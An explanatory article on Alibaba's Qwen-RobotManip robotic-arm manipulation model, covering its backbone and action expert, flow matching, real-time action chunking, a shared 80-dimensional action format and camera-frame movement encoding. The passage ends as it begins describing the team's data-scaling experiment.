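# Qwen-RobotManip: Alibaba's robotic-arm manipulation model of June 2026

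## What Qwen-RobotManip is and the problem it addresses

Qwen-RobotManip is an AI model that controls robotic arms. It takes images from one or more cameras and a written instruction, such as "put the red cup on the tray", and outputs a sequence of arm movements. The Chinese technology company Alibaba released it on 16 June 2026, alongside Qwen-RobotNav, which steers mobile robots, and Qwen-RobotWorld, which predicts how a scene will change (TechNode, *Alibaba unveils Qwen robot series with three foundation models for embodied AI*, 2026). The model comes from the team at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab research unit that makes the Qwen language and image models, according to Chen (2026) in *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models*, an article in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post.

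Most of the public evidence about the model comes from its developers. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (Yuan, Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, its training and nearly all of its tests. The developers trained it on about 38,100 hours of manipulation data, roughly two thirds of which they synthesized from videos of human hands. The model ranked first among general-purpose entries on RoboChallenge, a benchmark that runs submitted models on physical robots, with a 45% success rate.

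### From an instruction to a movement

A robotic arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint. The arms discussed here mostly have six or seven joints and end in a gripper with two parallel fingers. The arm receives numerical commands many times a second, and these commands have two common forms. Under joint control, each command lists an angle for every joint. Under end-effector control (the end-effector is the working end of the arm, here the gripper), each command gives a position and an orientation for the gripper, and software calculates the joint angles needed to put it there. Either way, one more number sets how far the gripper opens.

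A robot arm told to "put the red cup on the tray" has to reach for the cup, close the gripper, lift, carry, lower and let go. Suppose it has seven joints, receives 30 commands a second and takes ten seconds. With seven angles and one gripper value per command, the seven-word instruction has to become 2,400 numbers. *Qwen-VLA*, an Alibaba Cloud web article about an earlier robot model, uses almost the same example and calls the step from words to movement a form of decompression. Unlike compressed data, however, the words do not contain everything needed to produce the movement. If someone slides the cup five centimetres to the left, most of the 2,400 numbers change but the instruction stays the same, so the missing information has to come from the cameras.

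Developers usually train a model for this by example. A person steers the arm remotely through the task while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Each recording, paired with its instruction, is called a demonstration. Training adjusts the model until it can take the images and joint positions from a given moment and output something close to the person's next command.

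A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts this process with a vision-language model, a network that others have already trained on enormous amounts of ordinary pictures and text. It can already pick out a red cup in a photograph or tell a tray from a plate. Developers add a part that outputs movements and train the combination on demonstrations. They may not need to record a demonstration for every colour of cup. But pictures and text from the web contain very little about how hard to squeeze a cup or when to let go of it. "Seeing is not acting", as the Qwen team put it in the announcement that Jungco (2026) quotes in *Alibaba Unveils Qwen's First Suite of AI Models for Robots*. The model has to learn these skills from robot data, normally by pretraining on a large mixture of recordings from many robots and then fine-tuning on a smaller set for one robot or one group of tasks.

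### Why robot data is hard to pool

Language models improved for years largely because their developers could keep adding text. Robot developers would like to do the same and mostly cannot.

The obvious obstacle is that an hour of demonstrations takes at least an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's. Unlike text, such recordings are not a by-product of daily life. Yuan and colleagues gathered nine open robot datasets totaling a little over 11,000 hours, nearly a third of it from simulation.

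The recordings are also narrow, because each laboratory uses its own robot in its own workspace. DROID, one of the better-known collections, holds about 95,000 demonstrations from 86 environments, but all use the same model of arm, the seven-joint Franka Panda. AgiBot World, which supplied about 2,400 hours, covers some 200 types of task on a single two-armed robot.

The laboratories' recordings are hard to pool into a broader dataset because two robots can make the same motion and record it in different numbers. If a gripper carries the red cup 20 centimetres to the right, a laboratory whose first axis points forward from the robot and whose second points left records the displacement as (0, −20, 0). A laboratory whose first axis points right records (20, 0, 0). Joint angles are even harder to match. A six-joint arm and a seven-joint arm produce lists of different lengths, and even when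 two different arms have the same number of joints, the same angles put their grippers in different places. Some datasets store the gripper's target position, while others store the change from its current position. Yuan and colleagues even found datasets that used different joint-angle conventions for the same model of robot.

During training, the model therefore sees similar images and identical instructions paired with different correct answers. If it can't tell which convention applies, it has no single right answer to learn. If it can tell, perhaps because the robot's arm is visible in the image, it can fit both sets of numbers. But it may then have to learn the same movement separately for each robot, which would make the pooled data much less useful than its size in hours suggests.

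The Qwen team therefore argues in its technical report that robot data must share one format before adding more of it will help much, and calls the shared format "a prerequisite for data scaling itself". The team calls this process alignment, which here refers to how the data is recorded, not to an AI system's goals or values. According to Alibaba Cloud's own summary, *Qwen-RobotManip*, a common format also fails without diverse data, because a model that has seen only a few situations will not cope with new ones. The slogan "alignment unlocks scale" leaves out this half of the thesis.

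Earlier developers knew about the mismatch and, according to Yuan and colleagues, tried shared network designs, labels that identify the robot, and common ways of encoding actions. Yuan and colleagues object that none of these represented the same physical motion with the same numbers on different robots. Whether that consistency is necessary is an empirical question, and the Qwen team's previous model provides some of the evidence.

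### From π0 to Qwen-VLA

The general design of Qwen-RobotManip goes back to *π0*, which the American company Physical Intelligence published in October 2024. Black, Brown, Driess and colleagues took a vision-language model as the backbone and added an action expert, a smaller network that produces the movements. The action expert outputs a short run of future commands, called an action chunk, all at once. It uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them in a few steps towards a plausible movement. The team chose this method because it gives precise, continuous values fast enough for dexterous tasks.

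Its successor, *π0.5*, by Black, Brown, Darpinian and colleagues, followed in April 2025. The subtitle refers to "open-world generalization", meaning that the robot should work in places absent from its training data. The Qwen team adopted the practice of mixing ordinary image-and-text data into the robot training, and cites *π0.5* among the works showing that this helps a model generalize.

Alibaba started later. In October 2025 one of its executives announced a "small team for robotics and embodied AI" inside Qwen, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba's Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025). Qwen-VLA followed in late May 2026, about three weeks before Qwen-RobotManip. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), the Qwen team set out to replace specialized models with a single one that could move objects, navigate buildings and predict trajectories. The model's backbone is Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language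 model with about four billion parameters, and its action expert adds 1.15 billion.

The team trained it in four stages. They first trained the action expert on text and movements with no images at all, then trained the whole model on the full mixture of data, then fine-tuned it on selected demonstrations. In the last stage they used reinforcement learning, letting the model attempt tasks in a simulator and rewarding success. The main success rates were these:

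| Test | Setting | Qwen-VLA | Best rival in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | simulated single arm at a table | 97.9% | 98.6% (Abot-M0) |
| RoboCasa-GR1 | simulated humanoid, kitchen tasks | 56.7% | 58.3% (Abot-M0) |
| Simpler-WidowX | simulated small single arm | 73.7% | 64.6% (StarVLA) |
| RoboTwin Easy / Hard | simulated pair of arms, 50 tasks | 86.1% / 87.2% | 86.0% / 85.0% (Abot-M0) |
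| R2R | simulated navigation in unseen buildings | 57.5% | 56.9% (StreamVLN) |
| ALOHA, familiar conditions | physical pair of arms | 83.6% | 71.6% (π0.5) |
| ALOHA, changed conditions | new colours, objects, positions, backgrounds or instructions | 76.9% | 41.5% (π0.5) |

In the simulated manipulation tests, a single Qwen-VLA model roughly matched models that had been fine-tuned separately for each benchmark, which is a respectable result. Its clear lead on Simpler-WidowX deserves less weight because the team ran the reinforcement learning in the same family of simulated environments. The RoboTwin lead is also fragile, since the team's Qwen-RobotManip comparisons, published in June, list StarVLA at 87.3% on the Hard setting, slightly above Qwen-VLA. The ALOHA results are more impressive, though they come from a separate version that the team fine-tuned on its own recordings from that robot.

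### How Qwen-RobotManip differs

Qwen-RobotManip keeps Qwen-VLA's Qwen3.5-4B backbone and flow-matching approach but drops navigation. It is trained without reinforcement learning. The team used more than 1,000 hours of in-house robot recordings for Qwen-VLA, but the manipulation data for Qwen-RobotManip's pretraining came from open robot datasets and open videos of people. The "fully open-source" description in press coverage applies only to this manipulation data, because some of the image-and-text data the team mixed in is proprietary.

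The most important difference for the thesis is the treatment of conflicting formats. In Qwen-VLA, the team left every dataset's movements in their original form and told the model in words which form to expect. For the cup task, the prompt would include the robot's name, the fact that it has two arms, the number of commands per second, and the number of commands wanted, followed by the request for the red cup on the tray. The numbers describing the movements went into the first free places of a fixed-length list. The first place might hold a joint angle for one robot and a sideways shift of the gripper for another, and the prompt was the model's only explicit guide to which one it held.

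Qwen-RobotManip converts every robot's state and movements into a common 80-dimensional vector, in which each position has a fixed meaning. Where camera calibration is available, the vector expresses gripper movements relative to a chosen camera, so moving a cup 20 centimetres to the right in the camera's view gives the same displacement whichever way the robot's base points. One version of the model also receives a record of the robot's recent movements, from which it can infer how that robot behaves. The prompt still names the robot, but the model no longer relies on the prompt alone to account for differences between robots.

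Qwen-VLA's results count against the strongest version of the team's thesis. On the physical ALOHA robot, pretraining on unconverted data raised Qwen-VLA's average success rate from 48.5% to 83.6% in familiar conditions and from 36.2% to 76.9% in changed ones, compared with the same network without that pretraining. Evidently, a model can benefit greatly from pooled data that has no common physical format, provided its input specifies which robot it is controlling. That leaves a narrower and more believable claim, that a common format makes each additional hour of data more useful. Testing this claim requires two models that differ only in the format. Qwen-VLA and Qwen-RobotManip differ in too many other ways, and even their scores on shared benchmarks are not directly comparable, because the team fine-tuned Qwen-RobotManip separately for each benchmark.

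### The comparison systems

Six other systems recur in the tests of Qwen-RobotManip:

- π0.5, the 2025 model from Physical Intelligence, is the main rival and appears in almost every comparison.
- StarVLA is an open codebase for building VLAs; the StarVLA model in these tests had no large-scale robot pretraining, which makes it a check on what fine-tuning alone can achieve.
- GR00T is Nvidia's family of open models for humanoid and other robots, and different tests use different versions of it.
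- DM0 is the strongest rival in the team's RoboChallenge comparison.
- Abot-M0 is a 2026 model with robot pretraining that scores well on the standard simulated benchmarks.
- RLDX-1, also from 2026, held the best previous result on RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated kitchen tasks.

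## How an image and an instruction become an arm movement

Qwen-RobotManip controls an arm in a repeating cycle. It takes the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint and gripper positions, and outputs an action chunk. The arm carries out part of the chunk, then the cycle restarts with new images. In each cycle, the backbone processes the images and instruction, and the much smaller action expert produces the commands.

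### The backbone and the action expert

The backbone, Qwen3.5-4B, processes tokens, each a list of numbers representing a small piece of the input. An image encoder turns patches of every camera view into tokens, and each word or part of a word in the instruction also becomes a token. The backbone processes them all in a single sequence. An operation called attention lets each token take in information from others, weighted by relevance, so the token for "cup" can pick up information from the patches where a cup appears. After the last layer, each token is a list of 2,560 numbers. Qwen-RobotManip passes these lists to the action expert instead of using them to choose the next word, as a chatbot would.

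The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes the action expert as a transformer with ten blocks, a width of 768 numbers per token and 12 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation. A rough estimate from these dimensions is 200 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the backbone has and far fewer than the 1.15 billion in Qwen-VLA's action expert.

The expert's input is one token for the robot's current state, followed by tokens for the unfinished action chunk, which begins as random numbers. Within each block, self-attention first passes information among these tokens, so that the command to close the gripper can fit the reach before it. Cross-attention then brings in information from the backbone's last layer, along with the position of each camera. Finally, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately.

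The blocks alternate between attending to the backbone's image tokens and its language tokens, with five blocks for each. The team intended this to ground the movement separately in the scene and in the instruction. The separation is probably incomplete, because the backbone has already processed images and words together, so its language tokens can contain information about the scene.

The finished chunk lists the commands in the common 80-dimensional vector. The robot's software picks out the entries that apply to its arm, converts gripper movements to joint angles where necessary, and sends the results to the motors.

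### Flow matching

The simplest way to train an action expert would be to have it output the demonstrated chunk directly and penalize the squared error. This fails when demonstrators act differently in the same situation. Suppose a vase stands between the cup and the tray, and half the demonstrators carry the cup around the left side of the vase and half around the right. The path with the smallest average squared error runs down the middle and hits the vase.

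Flow matching, the method Qwen-RobotManip shares with π0, avoids this by building the chunk gradually out of noise. Call the demonstrated chunk a, and let ε be a set of random numbers of the same size. For each training example the program picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)ε + t·a

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the demonstrated chunk. The expert receives the mixture, the time t, the robot's state and the backbone's output, and predicts the velocity a − ε, which is the direction and distance from the noise to the demonstration. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction.

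If a chunk held just one number, with a demonstrated value of 0.5 and noise of −1, the correct velocity would be 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. At t = 0.25, the expert would receive 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.625, and training would push its output towards 1.5.

When the model controls a robot, there is no demonstrated value to aim for. The program draws fresh noise as the starting number and then takes four steps. In each step, the expert predicts a velocity and the program adds a quarter of it to the number. This is called Euler integration. If every prediction is right, the number goes from −1 to −0.625, −0.25, 0.125 and finally 0.5.

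A single full step would also have reached 0.5, because the velocity in this example never changes. The extra steps matter when there is more than one good answer. In the vase example, −1 can stand for passing on the left and +1 for passing on the right, with each in half the demonstrations. At t = 0 the number is pure noise and unrelated to either side, so the best prediction points to the average, 0. One full step would end there, and the arm would hit the vase. In four steps, a perfectly trained expert that starts from 0.8 moves to 0.6, then 0.49, 0.62 and 1.0. Once some of the noise has gone, a number above 0 is more likely to have come from a demonstration that went right, so the later velocities point that way. A start at −0.8 ends at −1. The random starting point determines which side the arm takes, and the resulting path is one that somebody demonstrated.

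Four steps is fewer than the ten Black, Brown and colleagues used for π0. In the team's tests, the version of Qwen-RobotManip that receives execution history moved jerkily with four steps and needed ten.

The program draws each training time t from a distribution called Beta(1, 1.5), which favours small values, so about 65% of the draws fall below 0.5, where the mixture is mostly noise. π0 uses practically the same distribution. Its developers, Black, Brown and colleagues, compared the task with image generation, where a caption leaves so much open that at high noise a network need only predict something like the average picture, which is fairly easy. A robot's camera images narrow down the right movement much more, so at high noise the network must work out from them where the arm should go. The developers suspected that this was the hard part and deserved more of the training. Other developers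 have followed them, and *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), which describes a robot model released the same month as Qwen-RobotManip, gives a similar justification for favouring noisy mixtures.

### Training the two networks together

The backbone has about four billion parameters and must process several images and an instruction for each training example, so it accounts for most of the computation. Its output doesn't depend on the noise or on t, so the Qwen team runs it once per example and uses the result eight times, each time with new noise and a new t for the same demonstrated chunk. This gives the expert eight training samples for little more computation than one would take. The data doesn't become more varied, however, because all eight samples come from the same demonstration.

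Training also uses the prediction error to update the backbone. It computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter to reduce the error, and Yuan and colleagues apply it to both networks at separate learning rates. Describing photographs rarely requires the exact angle of a cup's handle, but gripping the cup does, and these updates can train the backbone to keep such details. They could also damage what the backbone learned from pictures and text, so the team mixes ordinary image-and-text data into the training.

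In a later model, described in *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, instead uses a "stop gradient" to prevent the action expert's errors from altering the backbone. The backbone still learns about robots by predicting movements encoded as tokens, much as a language model predicts words. Both approaches try to give the backbone robot knowledge without losing its general knowledge. The Qwen team's ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component, did not test a blocked gradient, so they can't show which approach would suit Qwen-RobotManip better.

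### Three ways to connect the networks

The team did test how the expert should get its information from the backbone. π0 and π0.5 connect the two networks through shared self-attention, where action tokens attend to the backbone's tokens layer by layer. Yuan and colleagues compared three designs, of which the first is the closest to that arrangement:

- In layer-wise self-attention, the expert works on copies of the backbone's image and language tokens alongside its own, and after each of its layers it blends in the features from the corresponding backbone layer.
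- In last-layer self-attention, the expert also works on copies of the backbone's tokens, but only from the last layer and with no further blending.
- In last-layer cross-attention, the expert keeps only its own tokens and looks up information in the backbone's last layer. This design adds a few learnable query tokens, extra tokens with trained starting values that gather information from the backbone and share it with the action tokens.

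The team pretrained all three on robot data alone, without the structured prompt or execution history, and fine-tuned them on the simulated LIBERO tasks. The test was LIBERO-Plus, which alters those tasks in seven ways. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| What changes | Layer-wise self-attention | Last-layer self-attention | Last-layer cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 74.5 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
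| Robot's starting position | 74.3 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 86.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Lighting | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Background | 96.0 | 98.9 | 97.7 |
| Sensor noise | 94.9 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
| Object layout | 86.1 | 88.1 | 87.3 |
| Overall | 86.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 |

The team adopted the third design because it had the highest overall score and needed the least computation. The lower computation is the better reason, since only 1.1 points separate the best overall score from the worst, and the cross-attention design leads on only three of the seven changes. Elsewhere in the same technical report, the base version of Qwen-RobotManip scores 89.0% on LIBERO-Plus in one table and 90.1% in another, a gap as large as the one between the best and worst designs. The results do suggest that the connection requiring less computation loses little or nothing in performance, which is useful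 for a model that has to run quickly.

The final model may not match the winning design as tested. Yuan and colleagues write that they used that design "in all subsequent experiments", but their main description of the architecture never mentions query tokens and has self-attention cover only the state and action tokens. The main description also emphasizes the alternation between image and language tokens, which is missing from the account of the comparison. In that account, all the expert's tokens attend to the backbone's last layer. The team may have dropped the query tokens later or left them out of the description, so anyone rebuilding the model from the technical report would have to guess. The scores are close enough that the choice may not affect performance much, but the 87.5% was measured on the tested design and may not hold for the one in the main description.

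### Running the model on a robot

In the team's deployment setup, a remote server runs the model and exchanges images and commands with the robot over WiFi. The delay between taking an image and having the resulting commands ready therefore includes network time as well as computing time.

That delay is long for an arm that takes 50 commands a second and so needs a new one every 20 milliseconds. Black, Brown and colleagues timed π0 with three cameras on a consumer graphics card. It took 86 milliseconds in total: 46 to process the images and other inputs, 27 for all ten flow-matching steps and 13 for the network connection. Yuan and colleagues give no such timings in their account of deployment. Their model has a somewhat larger backbone than π0 and takes fewer steps.

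Action chunks help because one computation supplies many commands. But the arm pauses if it finishes a chunk before the next one is ready. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) attributes jerky transitions and longer execution times to these pauses. They also change how the robot moves, so the model may face situations unlike those in its training data.

The Qwen team's remedy is real-time chunking, which *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduced for models of this type. The server computes the next chunk while the arm is still carrying out the current one. This overlap alone could make the arm jerk sideways, because the current chunk may be taking the cup to the left of the vase when a new one arrives that goes right. Averaging the two would send the cup toward the vase.

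Real-time chunking makes the new chunk continue the old one. With a chunk of 16 commands and a delay of four, the arm will carry out four more commands from the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the method fixes the first four commands of the new chunk to those values. The next seven overlap with the rest of the old chunk, and the method pulls them towards the old commands, strongly at first and then less and less. The last five lie beyond the end of the old chunk, and the model generates them without constraint from the old ones.

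Flow matching makes the pull possible without retraining. At any time t, the current numbers plus (1 − t) times the predicted velocity give an estimate of the finished chunk. Halfway through the one-number example, the estimate is −0.25 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.5. At each step, the method compares this estimate with the old chunk and adjusts the velocity to bring the estimate closer to it.

Black, Galliker and Levine tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on a pair of six-joint arms, in six tasks that included lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. They compared it with stopping between chunks and with two ways of averaging overlapping chunks, over 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time. They also added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking completed work at the highest rate at every delay and did not slow as the delay grew, while stopping between chunks became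 steadily slower. With the added delays, the averaging methods made the arms oscillate enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking's adjustments raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

This is good evidence for using the method over WiFi, though it comes from a different model, and the Qwen team's ablations do not test real-time chunking separately. But a later paper, *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026), found that the method can produce a narrower range of movements than the original model would. This happens when the demonstrators' next moves depended on something earlier that the current images and robot state do not show.

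### Why the arm reacts slowly

Yuan and colleagues write that four integration steps enable "low-latency real-time control", yet they list latency among the model's limitations. Both can be true if "real-time" means only that the robot always has a next command ready, as in *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026). The arm could then move without pausing while still acting on an old image.

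π0's published timings give an idea of how old. On its 50-command robots, π0 starts a new computation every half second. If someone knocks the cup just after the cameras have taken their images, the next images come half a second later and the commands based on them another 86 milliseconds after that. For nearly 0.6 seconds the arm keeps following a plan for a cup that has moved. A cup sliding at 30 centimetres a second would by then be about 18 centimetres away. Starting computations more often shortens the wait, and in the simulated tests by Black, Galliker and Levine real-time chunking did better with more frequent updates. But the commands can never be fresher than the computation and network delay allow.

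Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed chunk length and the latency "constrain applicability to tasks requiring reactive sub-second control". The model is therefore poorly suited to catching a cup as it falls off the table. The delay matters less when picking up a cup that has slipped from the gripper and come to rest, because the cup will still be there when the next chunk arrives.

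## One action format for different arms, and whether it makes more data useful

The Qwen team's thesis that a shared format makes more data useful depends on two features of Qwen-RobotManip's action format. The format uses an 80-dimensional vector with fixed places, and it measures gripper movements from a camera's point of view.

### The 80-dimensional vector

Like Qwen-VLA, another earlier model, π0, could hold different quantities in the same place for different robots. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy*, π0's seventh place holds the gripper opening for a six-joint arm and a wrist angle for a seven-joint arm.

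Qwen-RobotManip's vector reserves 29 places for each of two arms and leaves 22 spare. A single Franka Panda has seven joints, and an ALOHA has two arms with six joints each. Their states would fill the vector like this:

| Part of the vector | Places | Filled by a Franka Panda | Filled by an ALOHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm: joint angles | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| One arm: gripper position and orientation | 9 | 9 | 9 |
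| One arm: gripper opening | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One arm: finger joints of a robotic hand | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Other arm, same layout | 29 | 0 | 16 |
| Spare, for example for the speed of a wheeled base | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 17 | 32 |

Three of the nine pose numbers give the gripper's position and six give its orientation. The six numbers change smoothly as the gripper turns, which makes them easier for a network to learn than three angles. Three angles would be enough to describe an orientation, but an angle jumps from 359 degrees to 0 even when the gripper turns slowly.

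Actions use the same layout with two differences. Gripper poses are given as changes from the current pose, while joint angles are still absolute targets. Changes of orientation take only three numbers, which form a rotation vector whose direction gives the axis and whose length gives the angle. A complete action therefore fills 14 places for the Franka and 26 for the ALOHA.

The action expert treats each arm's 29 numbers, plus 11 reserved places, as one token, so a two-armed robot has twice as many tokens as a one-armed robot. A learned label marks each token as belonging to a single arm, a left arm, a right arm or another category.

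Giving joint angles fixed places in the action format does not make them comparable between different arms. Gripper poses are more promising because a position in space doesn't depend on how an arm is built, but they match only if every dataset measures them along the same axes.

### Ignoring the empty places

A Franka leaves most of the vector at zero. If training penalized errors in those places, the model would spend effort learning to output zeros for an arm that doesn't exist. The team therefore multiplies each squared error by a mask value, m, which is 1 for a real number and 0 for an empty place. For one training sample, the loss is:

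loss = Σ m · (predicted velocity − correct velocity)² / Σ m

The sums run over every place in the vector and every time step in the chunk. The program then averages the result over the samples in the batch.

The division keeps robots whose commands contain more numbers from counting more in training. If every squared error is 0.01, the Franka's 14 errors for a single command add up to 0.14 and the ALOHA's 26 add up to 0.26, so without the division the ALOHA would count nearly twice as much. With it, both samples have a loss of 0.01. This gives the samples equal weight, but one with larger errors still changes the model more, so the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* is not strictly correct in concluding that every sample contributes equally to the gradient.

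The mask also removes bad data. If the team's checks flagged a time step as faulty, the mask blanks that step and everything after it in the chunk. When a person's hand leaves the picture in a human video, the mask blanks that arm from then on. A partly masked chunk still counts as a whole sample, so if only a quarter of its numbers are left, each has four times its usual weight.

### Movements as the camera sees them

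To make gripper movements comparable, the team measures them along a camera's axes. The conversion starts from three quantities, where e stands for the gripper's current pose, e* for the desired pose and c for the camera:

- t_ee* is the displacement from the current pose to the desired one, measured along the gripper's own axes.
- R_ee* is the rotation between the two poses, also in the gripper's axes.
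- R_ce converts a direction from the gripper's axes to the camera's axes, and its inverse, R_ec, converts back.

The displacement needs one conversion:

translation = R_ce · t_ee*

The rotation needs two. Reading from right to left, the formula converts a direction from the camera's axes to the gripper's, applies the rotation and converts the result back:

rotation = R_ce · R_ee* · R_ec

Together these make up the camera-frame delta pose. To carry out a predicted movement, the robot's software converts it from the camera's axes to the robot base's axes and applies it to the current gripper pose. The conversion uses the camera's orientation but not its position, so moving the camera without turning it does not affect the conversion.

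For example, suppose one camera watches two arms whose bases are turned 90 degrees apart, and each gripper moves 5 centimetres to the right in the picture. The first arm's base has its x-axis pointing away from the camera and its y-axis pointing left, so its log reads (0, −0.05, 0) in metres. The second arm's x-axis points right and its y-axis points away from the camera, so its log reads (0.05, 0, 0). Vision software usually defines a camera's axes as right, down and forward. With a level camera, the conversion for the first arm is

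(x, y, z) → (−y, −z, x)

and for the second arm it is

(x, y, z) → (x, −z, y)

Both logs now give (0.05, 0, 0), and the nonzero number corresponds to the direction the gripper moves across the picture.

Measuring movements along the gripper's own axes would also make these two logs match if both laboratories defined those axes the same way. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* uses that format. But laboratories define the axes differently, and even with a common definition, the recorded movements correspond less directly to the picture. When a gripper points down at the table, its "forward" is "down" in the picture, and that direction changes as the gripper tilts. In the camera's frame, a movement to the right in the picture has the same sign however the gripper is turned.

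The Qwen team says the benefit is that movements which look similar have similar numbers, but this holds only at similar distances from the camera. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a 5-centimetre movement to the right covers 30 pixels when the gripper is one metre from the camera and 15 when it is two metres away. The model still has to judge depth to convert pixels into centimetres.

### Why the team rejected the more compact formula

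The formula grew out of two papers from 2025. In August, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Actions in Camera Space*, argued that models see in camera coordinates but have to answer in the robot's. The DROID dataset alone has 1,417 camera viewpoints. A model trained on it to output movements in base coordinates must work out from each picture how the camera faces relative to the base. Zhang and colleagues instead converted the movements to the camera's frame with a compact formula:

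A_cam = T · A · T⁻¹

Here A is the movement in the robot's frame, and T is the full conversion from the robot's frame to the camera's, including the camera's position. They compared the two kinds of target on five simulated tasks, drawing camera positions from a pool of 300,000. Camera-frame targets raised the success rate with both types of action output tested, by about 14% in the better case.

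The compact formula treats each movement as a rotation about the camera followed by a shift. Suppose the gripper turns 10 degrees on the spot, one metre from the camera. Rotating everything about the camera by 10 degrees could swing the gripper about 17 centimetres through the air, so the formula has to add a 17-centimetre shift to bring it back. The recorded translation is then 17 centimetres for a gripper that went nowhere. Chen and colleagues isolated this extra term a month after Zhang and colleagues' paper:

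compact translation = R_ce · t_ee* + R_ce · (R_ee* − I) · t_ec

The second part grows with t_ec, the distance between gripper and camera, and magnifies mistakes in calibration, the measurement of where the camera is and which way it faces. If the measured direction is wrong by 4 degrees, the 17-centimetre figure can be off by 1.2 centimetres, enough to miss a cup handle. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped the second part. The remaining part is zero when the gripper turns on the spot, and for a real 5-centimetre movement the same calibration mistake causes an error of at most 3.5 millimetres.

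The Qwen team adopted this version, and Anzhe Chen, the paper's first author, became a core contributor to Qwen-RobotManip. The team also objected that the compact form produces more extreme values, which are rare in the data and so hard to learn.

Without the term, the adopted formula gives different values depending on which point on the gripper a dataset tracks, a problem the compact formula avoids. If one laboratory tracks the fingertips and another tracks the mounting plate 15 centimetres behind them, a 10-degree tilt around the fingertips moves the plate by 2.6 centimetres and the fingertips not at all. The Qwen team has to fix such differences when it cleans the data, by correcting the tracked point wherever the offset is constant. Dropping the term is probably still worthwhile, since a constant offset is easier to correct than an unknown camera error.

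Chen and colleagues got their most striking result in a simulated pick-and-place task, where they trained policies on a UR5 arm and tested them on a Fanuc arm absent from the training data. The camera-frame policy succeeded in 94% of trials, while π0 and policies using three other action formats all scored 0%. But the researchers had also shifted the robot's base and rotated the gripper's axes. The camera-frame format is designed to be unaffected by these changes, and an engineer could have corrected for them with a fixed conversion. After fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations from the Fanuc, the policy that used the gripper's own axes reached 92% and the camera-frame policy 98%. That smaller gap better indicates how much the format helps once the coordinate differences have been corrected.

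Others have since adopted similar formats. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) uses relative gripper poses in the camera's frame and adjusts the formula to limit calibration error. *H-VLA* (2026) goes further and converts the robot's current gripper pose to the camera's frame, whereas Qwen-RobotManip keeps its state vector in absolute coordinates.

### Telling the model where the cameras are

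Most robots have several cameras, and a movement to the right in one camera's view may be a movement towards another camera. The team therefore picks a reference camera for each arm and expresses the arm's movement in that camera's frame. For single-arm data, they pick the camera at random during training from all those available, on the wrist or elsewhere. For two-arm data, either both arms share a camera on the robot's head or beside the scene, or each arm uses the camera on its own wrist, with the arrangement chosen at random.

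A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so using it as the reference gives nearly the same numbers as the gripper-axis format, apart from a fixed rotation. Choosing the reference at random trains the model to express the same demonstrated movement in several ways, so it needs an indication of which one to use.

Camera positional encoding supplies that information. In the expert's cross-attention, each action token has a list of numbers called a query and each image token has one called a key. Their dot product determines how much the action token takes from that part of the picture. The encoding transforms the query using the pose of the reference camera, and the key using the pose of the camera that took the image. In simplified form, the product becomes:

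query · (T_ref⁻¹ · T_img) · key

T_ref and T_img are both measured from the same origin in the room, so the origin cancels out, leaving the pose of one camera relative to the other. If the image came from the reference camera, the two poses cancel completely. Otherwise, the relative pose lets the expert relate, for example, a cup handle seen by the wrist camera to a movement expressed relative to the overhead camera.

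The encoding uses 32 of each attention head's 64 numbers for camera pose and the other 32 for the order of time steps. The team applies the same transformation to the information that attention passes on, and also adds each image patch's viewing direction to its token, which gives the model information about how wide the camera's view is. This helps with the pixel problem above, although the model still has to estimate distance.

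All of this requires calibration, which many datasets lack. Chen and colleagues wrote that this gap kept them from pretraining on large collections. The Qwen team added a fallback for samples without calibrated cameras, in which the same places in the vector hold movements relative to the robot's base. This lets the team use more data, but it gives the pose places two possible meanings, so a flag indicates to the expert which one applies. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* gives no figure for how much of the corpus relies on the fallback, so it is unclear how far the camera frame unifies the training data.

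A missing camera calibration can sometimes be recovered. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (Xie, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Fudan University and the Qwen team, describes a method that needs only the video and the joint angles. It tracks a point on the gripper through the video, computes the point's position in space from the joint angles, and solves for the camera pose that fits both. It then draws a virtual robot over the picture and adjusts the camera pose until the virtual robot's outline matches the real one's.

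On a set of about 57,000 images of a Franka arm, the average error was 8 millimetres. But the method failed on six of 20 scenes from DROID, and on the other 14 it differed from DROID's own calibration by an average of 4.4 centimetres and 3.9 degrees. Some of that difference comes from DROID's calibration, which is visibly wrong in places. Still, errors of a few degrees are evidently common enough to justify the team's choice of formula. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) instead has the model estimate the camera's pose while it runs.

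### Does more data help more in the shared format?

The Qwen team tested its thesis by pretraining models on growing amounts of data in three formats:

- The raw format lists each robot's numbers in their original form and fills the rest of the 80 places with zeros.
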